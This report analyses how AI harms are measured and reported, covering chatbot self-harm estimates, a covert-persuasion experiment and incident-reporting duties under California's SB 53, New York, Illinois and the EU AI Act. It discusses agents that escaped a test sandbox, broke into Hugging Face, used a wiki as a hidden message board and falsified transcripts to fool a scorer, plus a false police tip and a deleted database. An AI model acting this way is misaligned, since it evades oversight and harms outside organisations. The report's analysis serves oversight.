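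Few employers have published audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether the law covers their software, so the others were not necessarily breaking it. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply or is ignoring it. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found problems with enforcement.

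Access to the software itself can reveal more than a published summary. After public records requests and months of negotiation, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model that Rotterdam had used to score welfare recipients. Its journalists then ran an experiment that they say showed the model systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups. But records requests work only against public bodies, and someone must first suspect the system. The wider problem has continued since the childcare scandal, and in May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

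Applicants usually need a court to get information from a private company. The Workday case has brought out facts that no applicant could have found alone, such as which employers had turned on the disputed features. But nearly four years after Mobley sued, the plaintiffs still lack data on age, and their expert has declined to give an opinion on causation. Connecticut has tried to make such cases easier to win. Mills reports that since October 2026, employers there cannot use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, but this doesn't help applicants discover that they have a claim.

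If the judge breaks up the age group in March, its members will have to sue separately. Each person might still obtain their own ratings and the names of the employers that had switched the AI on. But to show that the software treats older people worse, they would need records on thousands of other applicants, and a judge may be reluctant to order a company to produce those for one person's lawsuit.

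## Harm spread thinly across millions of conversations

Someone who confides in a chatbot every night for months may come to harm without any single reply that a lawyer or reporter could point to, whereas a rejected job applicant can point to a dated decision. Among harms of this kind, researchers have tried hardest to measure self-harm.

### Counting conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues first defined what to count: the number of conversations each year in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. The request for support defines exposure and the chatbot's response defines harm, so researchers can estimate the two separately.

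A comparison of 2024 with 2025 started with the AI Incident Database. A language model searched the entries and found two matches for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. Because one entry can describe many cases, the model also estimated how many each entry covered. Its estimates for 2025 totaled between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

Two of the twelve entries account for nearly all of that apparent surge. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, and three described safety tests that drew bad replies from chatbots. The other three were composites, or entries about a general pattern. One covered a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personas. The two behind the huge total covered a review of harmful personas on several platforms and OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs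 of suicidal thinking.

The AI Incident Database lists OpenAI's estimate as *Incident 1253* and dates the incident 27 October 2025, the day OpenAI published its figures. If OpenAI had published them the following January, the same conversations would have counted towards 2026. Under the database's 2026 guide, an aggregate claim like this might not get an entry.

The database's count, excluding the composites and safety tests, rises from two people to six. The OECD monitor's count, cleaned up in a similar way, rises from one case to three. Those numbers are too small to show a trend, especially when lawsuits had made the subject newsworthy.

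### What OpenAI published

The post behind the entry, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by December 2025, so 0.15% would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people fall into more than one group.

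These figures measure distress among users, much of which would presumably exist without ChatGPT. In the monitoring question's terms, they describe exposure. Including them in a harm count would confuse exposure with harm, which the question was designed to separate.

Mengesha and colleagues made better use of the 0.15% figure in a second estimate, which did not rely on incident entries. They estimated that the number of Americans using any chatbot each week grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and assumed that 0.15% of them had a relevant conversation each week. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate that about 60% of those conversations went badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

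| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm rose more slowly than exposure. The paper classifies this as "Mitigating", its term for growing exposure with less harm per use, with medium confidence. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, it puts the probability of "Mitigating" at 58.6%, "Escalating" at 9.8%, and "Unclassifiable" at 31.6%.

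The totals in the table are much less reliable than the direction of the change. OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, and warned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also counted any reply that fell short of its full guidelines, even if the reply didn't encourage suicide. The true number of harmful conversations could therefore be far below 4 million. The exposure figures are also unreliable, because OpenAI measured the 0.15% once, for one product, and the paper applies it to every chatbot over two years. As of May 2026, Google had published no equivalent figure for Gemini.

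The fall in harm per conversation is better supported. OpenAI estimated that substandard replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real use as it introduced new safeguards. Tests by Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also suggest a fall. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models, and reported in August 2026 that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They still struggled with less obvious cases, such as requests for creative writing that might be about the user's own death.

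### Why slow harm leaves no event to report

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her parents, her therapist or her best friend. In the autumn of 2024 her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and they assumed it was because she was looking for work.

The assumption was reasonable, because anxiety, insomnia and depression have many causes and were common long before chatbots existed. They also build up gradually, so the harm may have no specific date. A family that notices the change has little reason to suspect software, much as a doctor may not report a drug's side effect that looks like an ordinary illness. Most such harms would never pass detection or attribution, the first two of the six filters.

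A death can bring this kind of harm into the records, particularly if relatives find the chats and sue. In November 2025 the OECD's monitor created an entry, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), from seven lawsuits filed in California. The lawsuits named a defendant and alleged a cause, and journalists could report them. If someone had become more isolated over the same months and then slowly recovered, journalists would have had nothing to report.

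Even complete records of every death or breakdown would not settle which ones a chatbot had caused. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million people use chatbots and that a certain mental health emergency normally strikes 1.0 in 10,000 people a year. Chatbot use raises the risk to 1.1 in 10,000. Without chatbots there would be 10,000 emergencies among these people, and with them there are 11,000. Chatbots have caused 1,000 extra emergencies, but the chance that any particular one is among the extra cases is only:

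(1.1 − 1.0) / 1.1 ≈ 9%

As with the rejected job applicants, an editor who knew only these rates would have to conclude in every case that the chatbot probably didn't cause the harm. The editor could conclude that it probably did only if chatbot use more than doubled the risk. Transcripts can change the odds in a single case, for instance if they show that the chatbot urged somebody on, but few outsiders will see them.

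The 9% figure also depends on chatbots never preventing an emergency. The primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) accepts that people in crisis may benefit from chatbots. If chatbots prevented 2,000 of the original 10,000 emergencies and caused 3,000 new ones, the total would still be 11,000, but chatbots would have caused 27% of them. Statistics on the total could not distinguish this case from the first, although chatbots would have harmed three times as many people.

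### What 1,331 incidents involving children leave out

For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 public reports of AI incidents involving children. They took 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC, another public list, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers labelled the harm to the individual child where the report gave enough detail.

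The largest group, with 475 incidents, was harm to a child's dignity or identity. Nearly all of these involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation. Psychological harm came second with 409, including 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The researchers also prepared a label for desensitisation, in which a child gradually stops reacting to disturbing material, but never used it.

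Jiao and colleagues write that slow harms such as dependency and subtle persuasion "rarely produce a discrete reportable event", and that their ranking shows which harms reach the public. The ranking therefore does not rule out that AI desensitises children. Other pupils can see a fake nude image of a classmate, and a parent can take it to the police, but a child who has come to prefer a chatbot to other children may only look shy. The study also contains no child's own account of what happened.

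One of the cases they examined in detail involved a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months in an emotional relationship with a Character.AI persona. They labelled the harm as loss of life because that was the outcome the press reported. If the boy had lived, the relationship would probably not have appeared in any of the three lists.

The same case exposes a gap in safety testing. Companies usually check a chatbot's replies one at a time, but a child can become dependent over several weeks even if none of the replies breaks a rule. A company could review every reply, find no violation and have nothing to enter in its incident log.

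Jiao and colleagues recommend requiring companies to disclose incidents involving children, with standard details such as the child's age band. This should produce better records of exploitation and dangerous advice. It would improve records of dependency much less, because a company can report an incident only after someone has identified it.

### A one-point change in opinion

Political persuasion is another possible harm that no user could be expected to notice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second and third used an unmodified chatbot, but the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

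After eight weeks, covert persuasion had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 members, so a one-point shift means that roughly ten more people than expected gave a different answer. Nobody could identify those ten, because people change their minds about economic policy for many reasons, and a participant who did so would have had no reason to blame the chatbot. The effect is visible only in comparison with the unmodified chatbot, and even then barely, because a simple comparison of final answers between groups of this size has a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations either way, more than twice the effect. Researchers can narrow that margin by accounting for each person's initial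 views.

The researchers find the result reassuring. A chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so they argue that earlier experiments, which assigned people to such conversations, probably overstated the danger to democracy. That seems right for a chatbot that waits for the subject to come up. But a one-point shift among 100 million users would still move a million people, which could matter in a close vote if a company or government pushed all the users in the same direction.

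This experiment also shows that a harm missing from incident records isn't necessarily severe. The researchers looked for a diffuse effect with a suitable method and found a small one. An incident database would have shown no trace of it whether the true effect was one point or five.

### Opening company data to researchers

Mengesha and colleagues accept that some harms are too diffuse or private for incident reporting, and say that measuring them requires surveys and data from AI companies. These companies hold by far the most detailed evidence. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* attributes much of the present ignorance to the companies' deliberate secrecy.

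AI companies tend to publish only a few averages of their own choosing. In October 2026 OpenAI said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that under 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). An average can hide the heaviest users, who are probably at greatest risk. If there were 50 million teenage users, 2% would be a million people.

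Transluce's project is a more promising approach. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. It then released a privacy-protecting dataset on this use of chatbots, along with a template of its legal agreements with the companies. But the project measured how models behave and did not track what happened to real users.

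To find that out, researchers would have to connect chats with medical or death records, which makes the privacy objection serious. A former reviewer quoted in Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* compared the job to reading people's diaries. Users who expected strangers to study their chats might stop confiding in a chatbot, including some who have nobody else to tell. Researchers could reduce the intrusion by working inside a secure system that releases only totals, but somebody would still have to link the records.

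Automated sorting would spare human readers most of the chats, but it makes errors. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a study in which software searched public chatbot logs for conversations about mental health. Checked against 370 conversations that people had labelled, the software caught 87% of the relevant ones and correctly excluded 95% of the rest. If software with the same accuracy searched a million conversations, 1,500 of which (0.15%) involved suicidal planning, it would find about 1,300 of them and wrongly flag about 50,000 others. Fewer than 3% of its alerts would be correct. OpenAI's system must be far more accurate than this to produce an estimate as low as 0.15%, but the company's post gives no error rates for it, and the company acknowledges that small changes in method can change the result a lot.

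Even good data might not show whether chatbots caused the harm. People who are already in distress may turn to chatbots more often, so heavy users could have worse outcomes even if the chatbot had no effect on them or helped a little. Following the same people over time would show whether the heavy use or the distress came first, but it could not rule out that something else, such as losing a job, caused both.

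### Surveys and randomised studies

Surveys can reach people who use any company's chatbot or none, and they can ask for consent. So far they have mostly measured exposure. Brown University School of Public Health (2025) reported that more than one in ten American adolescents and young adults were using chatbots for mental health advice, rising to about one in five of those aged 18 to 21. But definitions vary so much that estimates of the share of AI users who seek mental health support from it range from 3% to 70%. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, put the share at 27% and warned that better figures will need agreed definitions.

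Ordinary surveys cannot reliably detect rare harm. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people, a survey of 10,000 would be expected to include one case, and people who have died cannot answer. Researchers can focus on people at higher risk. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed people who had experienced serious mental health problems and had turned to AI for support during distress. This is a good way to learn what such users want from a chatbot and how their use changes. But they may be reluctant to disclose suicidal thoughts to a survey company, and their answers cannot show how they would have fared without the chatbot.

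Randomised studies deal with that problem because chance decides who gets which chatbot, but they would need to be very large. By the same formula as in the hiring example, a study would need about 16.5 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 in 10,000. Even among people with a baseline risk of 1 in 100, detecting a 10% increase would take about 163,000 people per group.

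Only the largest chatbot companies have that many users. They could randomise the introduction of a safeguard, though it would be unethical to give half their users a chatbot they expected to cause harm. OpenAI, for example, has added reminders to take a break during long sessions. If it had first shown them to a random half of its users, it could have compared the two groups before showing them to everyone. Delaying a safeguard that probably works is hard to justify when lives may depend on it, so this method would suit minor features better than crisis responses.

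Researchers need far fewer people if they ask participants to report something more common, such as loneliness or hours of sleep. This also avoids linking chats to medical records. However, a change in a common outcome may not lead to a change in a rare one. A chatbot that makes thousands of people slightly lonelier may or may not cause more suicides, and a trial of a few thousand people could not show whether it does.

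## What reporting laws in the US states and the EU would have caught

Governments can require companies to report AI incidents rather than wait for journalists or lawsuits to uncover them. California has done this since 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect a year later. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report incidents since August 2025. But after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the state's law had not required a report, and lawyers still disagree about whether EU law did.

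The state laws cover models that a developer uses only internally, but an incident generally counts only if it kills or injures somebody. The AI Act's threshold for harm is much lower, but the Act may not apply to a model that a company is still testing.

### Who must report, and to whom

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law's text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

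New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of California's wording. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

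| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
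| First annual summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The 24-hour warning goes to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police. An ordinary report can be brief. The official form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials do not have to review those reports.

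California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by keeping an investigation open. None of these deadlines starts for a company that has not looked for incidents. Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in that its model carried out in January 2026, so even if all three laws had covered the break-in, no deadline would have started until August.

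These laws require smaller companies that train frontier models to report incidents too, but they penalize only large frontier developers for failing to do so.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three laws define a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.
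- **Catastrophe:** "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception:** a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a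 cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

These thresholds are very high. If a foreign intelligence service copied all the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category unless someone died or was injured as a result. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed.

### The Hugging Face attack under California's law

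The attack had two features of a catastrophic risk, since agents escaped OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. At a state Assembly committee hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

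SB 53's exclusion for safety tests appears only in the deception category and covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. If the agents also deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, the exclusion should not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published in late July, described the exclusion too broadly when it wrote that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

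There is some evidence that the agents deceived their developer. METR's report, published 16 days after Snow gave his answer, described agents falsifying transcripts to fool the test's automated scorer. OpenAI could argue that fooling a scorer is not deceiving the developer, and that a break-in at one company reveals little about the risk of 50 deaths. A critic could reply that the scorer was one of OpenAI's controls, and that agents able to break into a company unprompted could do far more damage elsewhere. Snow's conclusion is probably right, because "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a strict standard, but the case is less clear-cut than his short answer suggests.

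If the law had applied, its deadline would have made little difference in July. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August and a 72-hour deadline on 23 July, both after the company went public on 21 July. An earlier report would have helped much more. OpenAI employees first saw the agents' message board around 26 May. If a law had required the company to report that sighting within 15 days, California officials would have known by about 10 June, a month before the attack. They might not have known what to do with the report, but OpenAI's July responders would almost certainly have known about an event that their own company had reported to the state.

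SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use and from models that circumvent oversight. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company fails to follow its own framework. Mission Local reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. If OpenAI failed to follow its framework, the state could have a case even though the attack itself was not reportable, but a penalty would not create an incident report.

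### Quarterly summaries that the public cannot read

The state laws also require large frontier developers to send officials a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company arranges. On paper, this duty is the most relevant to harms inside AI laboratories, because it applies even if nobody has been injured and the model has not been released.

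However, the duty covers assessments, and a company can assess a risk without listing the events that bear on it. OpenAI's summary for the second quarter of 2026 could have mentioned the May sighting and the security alert of 27 June. But the people leading the July response did not know about the May sighting, so whoever wrote the summary may not have known either. A writer who did know could still have left the sighting out if they did not consider the message board relevant to a catastrophe.

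Outsiders cannot check what the summaries contain. SB 53 exempts the summaries and incident reports from California's public records law, and requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's welfare model partly through public records requests, but a journalist could not obtain these documents that way. California's legislature wrote in the law that releasing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The state can still share incident reports with lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

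The public record will therefore consist mainly of an annual report from each state. Each report must anonymise and aggregate information about incidents, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's first report is due in 2027. If officials stand by Snow's interpretation, it will not include the Hugging Face attack, and it may well show no incidents for a year in which several companies' agents broke into other organisations.

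If the count were zero, companies might have had nothing to report, or they might be ignoring the law. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Illinois will give outsiders slightly more information. From 2028, large frontier developers there must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the audit report with redactions. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the rules on frameworks, which must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor could find that a company does not monitor its internal agents properly. Incident reports would not reveal this, because a company can't report incidents it doesn't detect.

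### What the AI Act calls a serious incident

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

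The EU definition closely resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident, except that most of the harms have to be serious. One death is enough, whereas the American definition of catastrophic risk requires 50 deaths or injuries. The state laws have no equivalent to the EU's fundamental-rights category.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Providers must report a serious incident to a national authority in the country where it occurred, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An organisation that uses such a system must also alert the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but if the EU postpones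 its high-risk rules as proposed, Article 73 may have little practical effect on hiring software until December 2027.

Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only a year later, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

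The Act does not define "undue delay", but a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for a first report. Signatories should report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. For the Hugging Face attack, a five-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 25 July.

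The cybersecurity category matters because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention hacking. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the attack caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, so it arguably falls outside that definition. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

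The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Article 55 duty. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. But the EU gives the public even less information than California does, because the Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives, or even an annual total.

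### Whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the lab

Parts of the AI Act suggest that it may not cover internal models. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Its preamble adds that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a developer uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

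Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the recent break-ins as a test of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

The Hugging Face case is easier for the AI Office than a future case might be, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was already a commercial product, so OpenAI could hardly claim that it was still in pre-release development. If every agent had run on the unreleased research model, the exemption would have been a much stronger defence.

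The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials that gather data outside a laboratory, and the agents' accidental escape does not fit that description well. The AI Office seems to have a stronger argument under the condition about people's rights. A model that breaks into another company's systems may expose personal data, and it is difficult to call that a purely internal process.

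This interpretation would still leave out most internal failures. If an agent gets past its restrictions and an employee stops it before it touches anyone else's data, the developer can say that the model was unreleased, the process was internal and nobody's rights were affected. Neither European officials nor the public would have a right to hear about such a near miss.

### OpenAI's report and the AI Office's investigation

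OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and it filed no formal report about a third case, involving a software registry called RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported the RubyGems case, and said that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 18 September).

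Independent security researchers had made the RubyGems case public a week earlier. They said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, because it reported only one of these events, apparently the worst. This is plausible, and a narrow interpretation may also be legally correct. OpenAI says the RubyGems activity caused no serious harm to anybody. But the company decides how to describe an event and whether it counts as a serious incident, and the AI Office can challenge that decision only if it hears about the event from someone else. Outside researchers revealed the RubyGems activity about four months later.

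On 14 October Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report. Fischer and Presta instead say the office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the incident insufficient. Constantin's account is more specific, and it leaves open whether OpenAI's original incident report was adequate.

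The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in a speech in Dublin the same day that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules. She said its requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, but did not name the recipients. Five days earlier, she had told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One subject was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The requests therefore appear to cover how developers contain and supervise their models in general, as well as the individual break-ins.

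A formal request has more force than an invitation to share documents, because the Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers. With one, officials may also be able to ask about things METR could not investigate, such as why OpenAI let the tests continue after its staff had seen the message board. The companies may respond that the research exemption puts those questions outside the Act. The Commission does not appear to have announced a conclusion by early December. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still called it unclear whether OpenAI had been obliged to report the attack.

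### Six events under both sets of laws

The table shows how the laws would apply to six events from earlier sections if all the laws were fully in force and, for the EU column, if each event had happened in Europe. Most of the answers are interpretations because no court has ruled on any of the laws' definitions.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to California officials | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it |
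| OpenAI's agents gain access to its own research cluster | Probably not, unless it counts as deception | Probably not, because nobody outside suffered harm and testing may be exempt |
| Claude sends police a false homicide tip | No | No, because no serious harm followed |
| An agent deletes a company's database | No | Probably not, unless the damage to property is serious |
| A hiring tool discriminates against older applicants | No | Yes, if the provider finds out |
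| Chatbots slightly raise the rate of self-harm among users | No | Not the overall rise, though an individual death might qualify |

The state laws would not clearly have required a report of any of the six incidents. They apply to events that could kill dozens of people, and none of the six came close to that. Fischer and Presta similarly write that none of the break-ins so far has clearly met the American reporting threshold.

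The hiring tool is the only event that would fairly clearly be reportable under EU law. Age discrimination in hiring breaches EU law on fundamental rights, and the provider must report the breach once it has established that its system probably caused it. But a provider with no data on applicants' ages could sell a discriminatory tool for years without becoming aware of a serious incident. The reporting duty could even discourage the provider from testing for bias, unless other rules require it to.

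The EU definition covers self-harm better when there is one identifiable victim. A general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so the relevant duty would be the one in Article 55. If a person died and the transcript showed the chatbot encouraging suicide, the developer would have good reason to report it, because the definition includes harm that a system causes indirectly. But a slight rise in emergencies across all users would not link the chatbot to any particular emergency. A developer could know from its own statistics that its product was probably hurting people and still have no individual incident to report.

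The state laws do not cover the deleted database, both because the harm was not severe enough and because of who was responsible. A company such as Replit, which builds an agent on somebody else's model, is not a frontier developer unless it has trained a frontier model itself. In the EU, a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, so only the developer of the underlying model might have a duty to report. That developer might never learn of the deletion, and a customer who recovered the data would struggle to show serious harm to property.

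In the police tip case, Anthropic knew what its model had done and notified the police itself, though no reporting law in the table required it to. If a false tip had led officers to raid the wrong house and someone had been injured, Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to report the incident under the AI Act. Under the state laws, the duty to report would have depended on whether a model that sends an unwanted form is out of its developer's control.

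### The argument over thresholds

California's legislators passed SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as "very light-touch". Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

New York's legislature passed a broader definition in June 2025. It covered a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face would have had a good chance of qualifying. The governor negotiated an amendment that replaced this definition with California's.

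Supporters of a high threshold worry that a lower one would flood officials with trivial reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that all frontier developers run a combined 600 million agent sessions a year, and an agent exceeds its permissions in one of every 100,000. If developers had to report every case, officials would receive 6,000 reports a year. If six of those were serious, officials would have to read a thousand reports, on average, to find each one. At four hours per report, reading them all would take 24,000 hours a year, or about 13 full-time employees.

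Thirteen salaries are affordable, especially since New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their reporting systems. The greater danger is that tired officials would overlook the six serious cases. To reduce that risk, a law could require a prompt report whenever a model enters or damages somebody else's systems, and a quarterly count of less serious events, sorted by severity. Developers could include the count in the quarterly document about internal use that they already have to send.

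Another objection is that reporting burdens companies. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state does not mean SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The law's preamble also mentions the need to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier. This is a good reason to limit which companies the law covers, as the computing threshold already does, but it is less persuasive as a reason to limit what those companies report, because the form needs only a date, an explanation and a short description. Finding the incidents takes more work. Anthropic had to scan 481 million transcripts, and one of the main public benefits of a broad duty to report would be the pressure on its competitors to do the same.

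The security objection is stronger, because a report on how an agent got out of a test environment may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed. A state office that collects such reports would attract hackers, and three states and the EU would each hold a copy. Officials could reduce the danger by asking for technical details only after the company has fixed the problem. The state laws require hardly any reports, but they already keep every report confidential, so the risk of publication is a weak argument for a high reporting threshold.

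A broader threshold would also better serve the law's stated purpose. According to SB 53's findings, prompt reporting should help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". A break-in at an outside company by agents acting without instructions is early evidence of such capabilities. If officials have to wait for an injury, they will learn of the threat only after it has done serious damage. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

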